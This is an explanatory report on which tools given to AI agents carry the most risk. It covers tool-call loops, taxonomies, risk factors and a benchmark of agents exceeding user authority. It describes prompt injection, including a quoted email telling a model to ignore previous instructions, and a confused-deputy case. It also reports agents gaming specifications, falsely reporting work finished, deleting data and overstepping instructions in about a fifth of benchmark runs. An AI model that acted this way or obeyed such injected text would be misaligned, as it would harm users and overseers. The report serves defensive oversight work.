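# Which tools given to AI agents carry the most risk and need the most oversight

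## What does it mean to give an AI agent a tool?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and a tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call to read, store, compute or change something. Examples of tools include a web search, a calendar, a payment service and an electronic lock. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes such a system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools, and notes that organisations can run these systems with little or no human oversight.

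Programs have called other programs for decades, but having a language model choose the call is new. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for company security teams, compares agents with conventional payment software, which applies rules its developers wrote in advance and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related letters, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing. People use agents for this flexibility, but it also means that nobody has specified in advance what the agent will do with a given tool. Whoever sets up an agent therefore has to decide which tools to connect and under what conditions.

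A hypothetical property manager looks after a few dozen rented flats. She has an assistant, built on a language model, that runs on the office computer, and she has connected seven tools to it.

| Tool | What a call does | What the tool reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Returns search results and the text of pages | The open web |
| Mailbox reader | Returns messages and attachments | The office mailbox, where tenants, owners, contractors and strangers write |
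| Notes | Saves text and returns it in later sessions | A file that the assistant can read and rewrite |
| Script runner | Runs a program that the model has written | The office computer, under the manager's own user account |
| Message sender | Sends emails and text messages | Anyone, from the office's address and phone number |
| Payments | Transfers money to a contractor | The business bank account |
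| Door control | Unlocks a door | The electronic locks on the buildings and flats |

On the first day she has switched everything on and asked for no confirmations.

### How a tool call runs

Suppose the manager types that the tenant in flat 12 has reported a leaking boiler, and asks the assistant to get it fixed. Her message goes first to the harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the place where they run. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness a little more broadly, as the layer through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, resumes earlier work and produces effects outside itself. The exchange then follows the order in *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

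1. The harness sends the model the manager's request along with a description of each tool, including the inputs it takes. The model never receives the program behind the tool.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here it might name the mailbox reader and ask for messages that mention "boiler" and "flat 12".
3. The harness takes the inputs out of that text, checks the call if someone has built in a check, and runs the tool.
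4. The harness sends the whole exchange back to the model with the result added, in this case the tenant's email. The email is now part of the model's context, the text from which the model works when it writes.
5. The model writes again. It may call another tool, perhaps the notes, to find out which plumber came last time. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary answer, or when it refuses or runs into a length limit.

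The check in the third step is optional. In Anthropic's basic loop, the harness runs whatever the model requests without checking it. A developer can make the harness compare each call with a list of forbidden actions, or hold it until the manager agrees. The customer's harness can't check calls to some tools before they run, because Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers. The model may search, read and search again several times there before the customer receives anything, so the customer's main decision is whether to switch these tools on.

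A tool's results also affect what the agent does next. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks about the weather. The model calls a tool that returns the user's location, San Francisco, and then passes that city to a weather tool. No person chose that input. If the location tool had returned the wrong city, the agent would have fetched the wrong forecast and presented it just as confidently.

The model produces only text. According to Anthropic's guide, it "never runs anything on its own". A model without a tool for sending messages can still write "I have told the plumber to come at nine", but the sentence will be false. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of receipts from a business trip, which a model without tools can read but not file. A wrong answer can still do harm without tools, but the manager has to believe it and act on it first.

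An agent often needs a credential as well as a tool, meaning a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a survey of some 177,000 public tools for perception, reasoning and action, gives the example of a user's files on Google Drive. ChatGPT can reach them if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the Google login, or a code tool with access tokens. All three sets of tools and credentials give the same access, so a list of tool names doesn't show everything an agent can reach.

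Stein explains past accidents in a similar way. Agents in real use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. They could do this because they had tools for irreversible actions, whose effects are impossible or very hard to undo. An agent's tendency to misbehave depends on the underlying model, but whether that misbehaviour changes anything in the world depends on the tools someone has connected to it.

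### Function, permission and autonomy

"The assistant can pay contractors" could mean that the payment tool has a function for transferring money, that the bank accepts the assistant's credential for transfers from a particular account, or that transfers go out without anyone reviewing them first. People confuse these meanings, but each needs a different remedy.

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that lists common software weaknesses, covers the weakness that lets a system do damage when a model's output goes wrong. It traces this weakness to three separate causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. In its example, an assistant summarises incoming email using a ready-made mail extension that can also send. An attacker writes an email that tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding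 it to the attacker. The developer could have chosen an extension that only reads mail (functionality). The mail service could have issued a read-only credential and rejected any attempt to send (permissions). Or the user could have had to review every draft and press "send" (autonomy). Each safeguard stops the attack at a different point, and none requires the model to recognise the trick.

Excessive permissions are easy to miss because a tool's name and description may not reveal them. OWASP describes an extension for reading data that logs in to the database with an identity that can also insert, change and delete records. It also describes one that fetches a single user's documents through an account with access to every user's.

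An agent's autonomy depends on how it is configured. Stein points out that Siri and Alexa ask for the user's input at most steps, while a user can set up a coding agent to take many steps from a single instruction. Autonomy can also vary by action. Anthropic's products let users mark each action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked, so a user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

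The OWASP scheme also does not quite cover the gap between what a system allows and what the user wanted done. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep the invoices moving. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, so the payment system cannot detect a problem. But the renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. The same thing happens if the property manager asks her assistant to pay the plumber's bill and it also buys the annual maintenance plan printed at the bottom.

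Practitioners worry about excessive agency more than they used to. It rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of the main risks in language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) drew on hundreds of security experts and thousands of real incidents. However, the magazine presents the rise as practitioners' judgement, and a ranking of concern is weaker evidence than a count of losses.

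Three controls follow from these distinctions. The first is *least privilege*, the security rule that an actor gets only the access its task needs. It applies both to functions, so a mail summariser gets no sending function, and to permissions, so a calendar assistant sees only the meetings of the person who asks. The rule is prominent in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries. The agencies say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a limit the property manager has already exceeded.

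Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software, probably because the steps of an agent's task are not known in advance. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST's request widely agreed that established security principles still hold for agents but need adapting.

An *approval gate* limits autonomy by making a tool call wait for approval from a person, or for a separate check, before it runs. The gate can be in the harness, in the tool itself or in the system behind the tool. In OWASP's example, the developer of a program that writes social media posts builds the user's approval into the function that publishes them.

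A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. If the manager's script runner worked inside one, a faulty script could damage only what she had put there. OpenAI warns that a harness does not inherently provide this isolation, though buyers may assume that an agent product includes it. The property office has no sandbox, so a script can open whatever the manager can.

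### Three sources of harm

A tool call can do harm simply because the agent makes a mistake. If two of the manager's plumbers have similar names, the assistant may pay the wrong one. It may also confuse flat 12 with flat 21 and unlock a stranger's door. Models also make things up, and OWASP lists such fabrication, whether from a weak model or a badly worded request, among the common triggers of damaging actions.

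An agent may also pursue something the user did not ask for. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. This is called specification gaming, where the agent meets the goal as stated but defeats its purpose. A property manager who asks for fewer open complaints might find that her assistant has been telling tenants their repairs are finished when they are not. NIST treats specification gaming as a security risk even when nobody has tampered with the model. The line between specification gaming and plain error is not sharp. An outsider could hardly tell whether the invoice agent that tried to renew a subscription had misread its instructions or taken a sensible goal too far.

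Finally, someone may manipulate the agent, usually through *untrusted content*. This is text, images or data that could have been written by someone other than the user or the operator (whoever deploys the agent). Almost everything the assistant reads on the web is untrusted, and so is most of the mailbox. An attacker can hide instructions in such content, and if the agent follows them, that is a *prompt injection*. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing a command to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address.

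The attack works because, in step four of the loop, the harness adds the email to the same context that holds the manager's request. The model has to work out from the text alone which of the two to obey. OpenAI says retrieved documents may shape an agent's behaviour as directly as the user's instructions do. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections and monitors traffic for them, but says these safeguards are not a guarantee.

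An open request can also manipulate an agent. In another case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An employee from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, though the employee could not have deleted the logs himself. Security engineers call this pattern the "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights uses the rights of a trusted program. Any tenant who could chat with the property manager's assistant could try the same thing.

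A mistaken payment and a fraudulent one look the same to the bank, and OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers damaging actions regardless of what made the model go wrong. This is a good reason to work on tools and permissions before causes. A filter for injected instructions won't stop an agent from paying the wrong one of two plumbers with similar names, whereas a payment limit caps the loss from either a mistake or an attack. The cause still matters in one respect, because an attacker can aim for the most damaging call within reach, which may well use a tool the task never needed, while an honest error affects whichever tool the agent happened to be using.

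## How have tools and their uses been classified?

Overseers need a way to classify an agent's tools so they can find the calls that could do the most damage. Biologists, psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have classified tools, mostly for purposes other than measuring harm.

### Animals and people

Biologists long relied on a definition that Benjamin Beck published in 1980. Roughly, an animal uses a tool when it holds or carries an unattached object and uses it to alter another object, another organism or itself more efficiently. This fits a chimpanzee that cracks a nut with a stone. But researchers also saw a wild gorilla use a stick to test the depth of water as it waded, which fits less well because the gorilla gained only information and the stick altered nothing of importance.

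*Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use* (St. Amant and Horton, 2007; published in *Animal Behaviour* in 2008) proposed a definition that covers both cases. It defines tool use as "the exertion of control over a freely manipulable external object" with one of two goals. The first is to alter the physical properties of a target (an object, substance, surface, medium, another organism or the user itself) through a dynamic mechanical interaction. The second is to mediate the flow of information between the user and its environment, or between the user and other organisms there. The gorilla's use of the stick meets the second goal, so it qualifies without having to alter anything.

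The part of the definition about the flow of information is broad enough to include a gorilla that tears up a sapling and brandishes it at an intruder, and an orangutan that hides from a predator behind a branch. By the same logic, the property manager's tools for reading her mailbox and sending messages would belong together, since both mediate information. Most classifications of AI tools separate them, because a sent message changes something outside the agent. In *On animals and tools* (Oxford University Press, 2012), St. Amant gave "the flow of information" as an example of a term that is hard to define, and asked whether it includes communication.

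Goals matter in this definition because the motion alone often doesn't show whether an animal is using a tool. A wasp pounds a pebble on the ground to flatten the soil around its nest, and a chimpanzee pounds a nut on the ground to open it. Both flatten the soil, but St. Amant and Horton count only the wasp as a tool user, because the chimpanzee's target is the nut and the flattening is incidental. People overseeing AI agents face a similar difficulty, because a record of a tool call shows what the agent did but may not show what it was trying to achieve.

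Beck and two colleagues revised his definition in 2011, and St. Amant accepts that the new version supersedes the original. The new version also includes attached objects that the animal can manipulate. Beck's original excluded the lever that a laboratory rat presses for food, because the lever is fixed to the box. None of these definitions sets a sharp boundary, and St. Amant and Horton quote Beck's own warning that tool use shades into other behaviour.

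*Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (Wenke, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) used the 2008 definition to study programs that learn by trial and reward. Its simulated agent had to push food out of a tube with a stick, as apes and crows do in a standard experiment. The agent could see its whole small world at every step, so it had no use for a tool that supplies information, and only the mechanical half of the definition was relevant. An office assistant, by contrast, knows almost nothing about flat 12 until a tool returns some text.

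Osiurak and Heinke (2018), in *Looking for Intoolligence*, doubt that tools are worth defining. A person whose roof leaks may hold a glass under the drip, which counts as tool use, or leave the glass on the floor, which may count as construction. Both solve the same problem with much the same reasoning. Osiurak and Heinke argue that any definition of tool use is "only of convenience" for psychologists who study people. They sort uses by how much of the maker's thinking the user has to repeat.

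- In *assistive* tool use, as with a road, a house or a chair, the user doesn't have to work out how the thing should be used. Seeing that one can walk or sit on it is enough.
- In *arbitrary* tool use, as with a light switch, a smartphone or a car, the user learns that a certain movement has a certain effect, usually without understanding why. The maker has fixed the movements in advance.
- In *free* tool use, as with a knife or a hammer, the user has to work out what the tool must do to the object before choosing and using it.

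Part of the evidence that arbitrary and free use are separate mental processes comes from patients with brain damage or disease. Some patients with damage to the left side of the brain try to pound a nail with a fork, and they also struggle with unfamiliar mechanical puzzles. Patients with Parkinson's disease can usually choose and use a hammer correctly, but they have trouble with learned procedures such as changing gear. The split is unrelated to danger, so a car and a light switch fall in the same class.

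The contrast between arbitrary and free use has a rough parallel in AI agents, although Osiurak and Heinke wrote only about living users. The manager's payment tool accepts a payee and an amount, and the assistant can't do anything else with it. Her script runner accepts any program the model writes, so the model has to invent the use. Osiurak and Heinke also note that a person can park a car to shade a picnic, which turns an arbitrary tool into a free one. The classification therefore applies to the use rather than the tool, and someone who reads only the tool's name may get it wrong.

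### Stages of automation

Engineers working on control rooms and cockpits had to decide how much of a job to hand to a machine. An influential older scale ranked whole systems on ten levels, from full human control to full autonomy. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the other three.

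Suppose the plumber's bill for the boiler arrives. The assistant could fetch the bill and compare it with the quote on its own, then suggest a payment and leave the transfer to the manager. The first two stages would be fully automated, the decision partly automated, and the action not automated at all. For access to the flat, the manager might instead decide that the plumber may enter at nine, and the assistant would unlock the door at that time. Here the decision is hers and the action is automated. Describing the assistant as helping with payments and doors would be accurate in both cases but would leave out this difference.

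Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They therefore judge a design mainly by its effects on the human operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The risk from a decision's consequences is a secondary criterion.

The four stages describe an AI agent less neatly than a cockpit, because an agent goes through all of them many times in one task. Even to search the web for a plumber, it has to decide what to search for and then act on that decision. Taken literally, a rule that "a person makes the decisions" would require the manager to approve every search. She has to specify which decisions she means, and to do that she needs to know what each tool does.

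### Tools for language models

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the revised definition of animal tool use. It keeps the requirement that a tool be external to its user and adds that a tool must be a function, which takes an input and returns an output.

Wang and colleagues sort tools by what they do for the model. *Perception* tools provide or collect information from the environment, such as the current time. *Action* tools change the state of the environment, for instance by posting on a website. *Computation* tools, such as calculators and translation programs, work something out without doing either. The scheme is related to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model with only computation tools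 arguably isn't an agent.

A tool may belong to several of these classes at once. Their best example is SQL, the standard language for giving instructions to a database. An agent with a single tool for running SQL can send it any of the following:

- `SELECT SQRT(16) / 10`, which does some arithmetic and reads no stored data (computation);
- `SELECT name FROM data`, which reads a list of names (perception);
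- `INSERT INTO data VALUES name`, which adds a record (action).

A longer command can do all three at once by counting the records in one table and writing the totals into another. If the manager connected her tenant database through such a tool, she could not tell from its class whether the assistant would read rents or change them. She would have to inspect each command or give the tool a read-only credential.

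The same survey also groups tools by the kind of task they help with, which hides even more about their risks. It puts a function that inserts a row into a spreadsheet under computation, next to a calculator, and one that deletes an image under non-text media, next to a program that answers questions about pictures. These groupings make sense for a researcher who wants to know where tools improve a model's performance, but they would mislead anyone looking for tools that can destroy data.

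In August 2025, NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* offered two taxonomies meant for wider use. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had held a workshop with about 140 experts that January. Participants proposed seven ways to classify tools: by function, access, risk, reliability, the form in which the agent uses them, how easily someone can monitor them, and how much discretion the agent has. Some suggested that combining several of these would be a promising direction for future work.

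The functional taxonomy groups tools by three broad purposes. Perception covers all tools that gather information, whether from internal databases, internet searches or the physical world. Reasoning covers planning, analysis (such as calculators and simulations) and resource management. Action covers seven types: authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions such as calendars, physical extensions such as robotic arms, interaction with people, and interaction with other agents.

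NIST classifies memory under reasoning, as a form of resource management. This is reasonable if memory means a scratchpad that helps a model keep track of a long problem. It fits less well for the property manager's notes file, which lasts between sessions and can be rewritten by the assistant. If the assistant copies a false claim from a tenant's email into its notes today, it may treat the claim as fact when it reads them next month. Calculators also count as reasoning tools, but they can't carry a false claim from one session to the next.

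NIST's other taxonomy is a grid. It sorts agent systems by what their tools permit and by whether they work in a trusted environment.

| Environment | Read-only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering from a chosen set of documents | Using a single application | A coding agent in a trusted code store |
| Untrusted | Researching the open web | Using a browser | Using a whole computer |

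Unlike the functional list, the grid accounts for permissions and for the chance that someone has planted text for the agent to find. NIST presents the grid as a starting point and suggests that users add finer grades of write permission and of trust. Sorting the manager's seven tools shows how much finer those grades need to be. Some of the entries below are judgement calls. For instance, the payment tool could also go under authentication, where NIST lists wallets.

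| Tool | Wang and colleagues | NIST, by function | NIST, by access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Perception, computation | Perception | Read-only, untrusted |
| Mailbox reader | Perception | Perception | Read-only, untrusted |
| Notes | Perception, action | Reasoning | Constrained write, trusted |
| Script runner | Any or all | Action (running code) | Write, trusted or untrusted |
| Message sender | Action | Action (software extension) | Constrained write, trusted |
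| Payments | Action | Action (software extension) | Constrained write, trusted |
| Door control | Action | Action (physical extension) | Constrained write, trusted |

The access grid puts the notes file in the same cell as the bank account and the front door, because the office controls all three systems and each tool can make only a limited kind of change. Calling the notes "trusted" is also too generous, since the assistant may fill them with text from strangers. The functional taxonomy separates the notes from the bank account by treating the notes as an aid to thought, but this plays down the fact that they can be altered.

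### A census of agent tools

Stein used these schemes, which describe what tools could do, to find out which tools people install. His census covers tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to agents. A calendar server, for example, might offer one tool that lists appointments and another that creates them.

Stein collected servers from GitHub, where programmers publish code, and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. He removed duplicates, projects that no one had starred, and entries that were not servers with clearly described tools. This cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, with a total of 177,436 tools. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, following the CAISI taxonomy, and each server as narrow-purpose or general-purpose. A narrow-purpose server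 gives access to a constrained environment, such as a single ticket-selling service, while a general-purpose one gives access to an unconstrained environment, such as a web browser or a whole computer.

Stein estimated use from monthly download counts on two registries where programmers get software packages. He could match download counts to 3,854 of the servers, which offered 42,498 tools. Weighted by downloads, the share of action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. He attributes the rise to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. The mix of published tools also differed greatly from the mix of downloaded tools.

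| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Programmers publish many tools for looking things up, but tools for taking action make up a larger share of downloads than of published tools. Anyone who judged the risk of agents from a catalogue of published tools would therefore underestimate how often people give agents the means to act. But part of the gap may come from the method. The published shares cover all 177,436 tools, while the download shares cover only the quarter or so that Stein could match, and servers on the two registries may differ from the rest.

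Downloads also don't measure how often agents use a tool, since an agent may use it many times or never after installation. A server's tools come together in one download, so the count doesn't show whether an agent went on to list appointments or create them. The count rises whenever a programmer sets up a coding agent on a fresh virtual machine, but it misses remote servers and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. Software tools made up 90% of downloads but about 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, which suggests a moderate tilt towards programmers. The initial 27% share for action tools probably rests on few tools, since MCP dates from November 2024. These problems are unlikely to explain all of the large rise in that share, but the 65% figure doesn't measure how much of agents' behaviour consists of actions.

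The labels are also less reliable if people disagree about them. Fourteen experts each labelled 100 tools as perception, reasoning or action, and matched the language model's label 81% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches expected by chance, was 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Six experts each labelled 100 servers as narrow or general purpose. They matched the model 72% of the time, but kappa was only 0.3. Most servers are narrow-purpose, so two people could often agree by giving the most common answer. The division between perception and action is therefore fairly reliable, but the figure of 45.4% for general-purpose tools is less certain.

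The experts' disagreement about generality is unfortunate because generality matters a good deal for risk. Stein argues that general-purpose action tools expand what an agent can do more than any other kind of tool. The experts may have disagreed because a tool can be narrow in one respect and general in another. For example, a tool that runs SQL reaches only one database but may be able to do almost anything within it.

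### From a class to a level of concern

Classifying tools is still useful. A developer can use the functional types to tell a customer what an agent can do, and an investigator can use them to report what kind of tool was involved in an accident. NIST had both uses in mind. The manager can use them to draw up an inventory, which shows that two of her seven tools bring in text from strangers, five can change something, and one of those five can run any program. She will also have to keep the inventory up to date, because the supply of tools no longer depends only on how fast people can write them. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

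These classes don't measure harm. The "action" class includes both setting a calendar reminder and transferring money from the business account. A perception tool can still expose sensitive information, since the mailbox holds tenants' bank details and perhaps their reasons for falling behind with the rent. NIST's workshop raised questions that the classes don't answer: how severe the possible harm is, whether its effects linger or compound, and whether anyone can reverse them. NIST adds that a classification by risk will depend on the conditions of deployment, which is presumably why it published the other two classifications instead.

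Stein tries to fill the gap by measuring stakes. He matches each tool to a work task and each task to an occupation, then takes that occupation's score from a US government survey. The survey asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation or finances. By this measure, most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, though some, including tools for financial transactions, support higher-stakes work. The measure works well enough for following a whole market, but it has an obvious weakness for assessing a single agent because it scores the occupation rather than the individual tool call. Editing a file gets the same score even if the file is the only copy of the tenancy records. The matching is also uncertain, since Stein's experts agreed only weakly on which broad field of work a tool served (kappa = 0.32).

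Schemes that assign oversight by tier try to judge consequences more directly, and they need facts about the deployment that no list of tools contains. The manager can learn from the tool's class that door control acts on the physical world, but not whether a mistaken call would let a plumber into an empty flat or a stranger into an occupied one. That depends on which door it is and who is at home.

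## What makes one kind of access riskier than another?

A tool's class doesn't measure harm, so an overseer also has to look at what a particular call could do, what could undo it and who would notice. Seven factors account for much of the difference in risk between kinds of access. Some depend on the tool and others on where it runs, so the same payment tool can be far riskier in one office than in another.

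### Seven factors

*Write permission* is the most familiar factor. A wrong call to the mailbox reader returns the wrong email but leaves the mailbox unchanged, while a wrong call to the message sender sends a tenant a message in the office's name. Among tools that can write, one that can only add records does less damage than one that can overwrite them. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write function to a connector that was read-only. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of agents that share the same systems, points out that agents often end up with excessive permissions because companies grant access by role and change it slowly, while the tasks they give agents change by the hour.

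*Reversibility* is how easily someone can undo an action's effect. If the assistant garbles a line in its notes, the manager can retype it. If it emails one tenant's rent arrears to another, she can't make the second tenant forget them. Reversibility depends as much on the surroundings as on the tool, because a deleted file can be restored only if a backup exists. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a benchmark of coding agents by Yubin Qu of Griffith University and colleagues. The benchmark's motivating example is a clean-up job in which the agent deletes every file it finds, including the only copy of the credentials for a live system.

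*Lasting effects* are different from irreversible ones, though the two are easy to confuse. A misleading page from a web search normally drops out of the assistant's context when the session ends, but a false line in the notes can come back in every later session. The manager could delete that line in a second, so the error is reversible, but it keeps doing harm until someone notices it. Unlocking a door may have only a brief effect, but the harm can be irreversible if a thief walks in before the door locks again.

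*Generality* is the range of things a tool can do. The payment tool can go wrong in a few ways that the manager could list, such as paying the wrong person, paying the wrong amount or paying the same bill twice. She couldn't list everything that might go wrong with the script runner, which might delete the tenancy records, upload them somewhere or change a setting she has never heard of. Its generality makes the script runner hard to check as well as powerful. A bank can apply a rule such as "no transfers above $500", but there is no equally simple rule for programs.

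*Stakes* are the size of the loss when a call goes wrong. The message sender and the door control both make changes that can't be undone. But a text that sends the plumber to the wrong flat wastes an hour, while unlocking a door by mistake could let a stranger into a room where a tenant is asleep. Money is a poor measure of some of these losses. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the direct harms from agents' actions into ten categories. Financial loss is one, and the others include privacy breaches, physical harm, lost data and decisions that affect another person's rights.

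*Visibility* is how soon someone notices the effect. A manager will find out about a wrong payment from the bank statement or from the plumber who wasn't paid, but a wrong note won't appear anywhere the manager normally looks. OpenAI advises security teams to ask which outcomes they would struggle to detect afterwards. A visible error can still do harm, but someone can prevent the next one. Hidden errors pile up, and some that could have been reversed on the first day no longer can be by the time anyone finds them.

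*Exposure to untrusted content* causes harm through the agent's other tools. The mailbox reader returns text that any stranger could have written, so an attacker can put a prompt injection there far more easily than in the output of the door control, which reports only whether the lock opened. Even if every call to the mailbox reader were harmless in itself, the tool would still raise the chance that the agent's next message or payment is wrong.

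### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI's August 2026 guide offers three measures that combine several of these factors for a whole deployment. An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, what it can do there and where it can send things. Its *effective blast radius* is how much harm it could still cause with the security controls working. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result it can cause before a person or system independent of it has to decide.

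OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The agent has broad access because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but it has still read the records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting the agent's access to data as well as its ability to send messages.

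On the property manager's first day, her assistant can reach the open web, the mailbox, everything on her computer, the bank account, every electronic lock and anyone with an email address or a phone. She has set no controls of her own, so the assistant could do nearly all the harm that this access allows. The worst it could do is probably empty the bank account or unlock every door in a building.

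Suppose the bank now holds any transfer above $500 until she confirms it. The reachable surface stays the same, because the assistant can still reach the account, but the largest transfer it can complete alone falls to $500. It could still make forty transfers of $500 and move $20,000 without anyone's approval, so she also needs a daily limit. For similar reasons, *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services, recommends limiting how fast an agent can call its tools, to contain one that gets stuck in a loop. It also warns against treating such limits only as a way to save money.

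The decision also has to be independent of the agent. If the assistant checks its own payment, it may repeat the misreading that led to the payment and approve it. AWS has five levels of maturity for tool security, and the lowest is for companies that rely on an agent's own reasoning to decide what it may do.

None of the three measures accounts for how likely an error is. An agent that could empty an account has the same maximum completed effect whether it errs every week or almost never. Comparing a tool that runs thousands of times with one that runs occasionally requires estimating how often each goes wrong.

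### A rough formula

A simple way to make that comparison is to multiply four quantities:

**Expected harm = number of calls × chance that a call is wrong × chance that nothing stops or reverses it × damage**

A wrong tool call is one the user would not have wanted, whatever caused it. All the figures below are invented. Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 searches and 100 payments in a year.

| | Web search | Payments | Payments with an approval gate |
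|---|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that a call is wrong | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that nothing stops or reverses it | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Damage from one wrong call | $5 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm in a year | $50 | $2,000 | $400 |

On average, the assistant can expect to make ten wrong searches a year and one wrong payment every ten years, but the wrong payments cost forty times as much per year. A gate that catches 80% of wrong payments would still leave them eight times as costly as wrong searches, and it would have to catch 97.5% to make the two costs equal. A firm limit of $500 on each wrong payment would also make them equal, without a gate, as long as the assistant didn't split a large bill into smaller payments.

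The seven factors affect different terms in the formula. Write permission, stakes and lasting effects mostly affect the damage. Lasting effects matter here because a single false note can spoil many later jobs. Reversibility and visibility affect the third term, because someone has to notice the error while it can still be undone. Untrusted content raises the chance that a call is wrong. Generality makes every term harder to estimate.

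The formula also helps the manager decide which actions to review. At ten seconds each, approving every search would take her almost 28 hours a year and save at most $50. At a minute each, approving every payment would take an hour and 40 minutes and save $1,600.

### How often agents overstep without an attacker

The 0.1% is the figure an overseer is least likely to know. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, published a measurement of something close to it. They tested whether agents stay within the authority a user's instruction gives them when no technical barrier stops them from exceeding it.

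The researchers began with 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. They found these in forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers. For each case they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would exceed it. They then changed the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent to make 242 further tasks. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. During a test run, the agent posted sensitive code there from the user's account, then reported the correct fix.

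Every task could be completed without overstepping, but the environment also allowed the forbidden action. A simulated user answered questions and refused anything out of bounds, but didn't volunteer information. Four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) each attempted all 286 tasks at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another language model judged the records. A person labelled 100 of them without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with it in 97 cases about whether the agent had overstepped.

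Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task.

The headline rate includes attacks, since 118 of the tasks contain malicious text. Better evidence of how agents behave without an attacker comes from 87 matched pairs of tasks, in which one version contained a malicious injection and the other an ordinary pressure, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the injection and 23.5% with the ordinary pressure, so removing the attacker did not make these agents safer. Developers may have trained them more to distrust suspicious commands than to resist shortcuts.

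Zhang and colleagues also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overstepping did direct harm. Agents overstepped 17.9% of the time when it did and 20.8% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). If agents took much more care when the damage was greater, the second term of the formula would fall as the fourth rose, and tools that can do more damage would be less worrying than they look. These results give the manager little reason to assume that her assistant will be more careful with the bank account than with a search.

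Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked something and overstepped, it asked nothing until after it had first overstepped.

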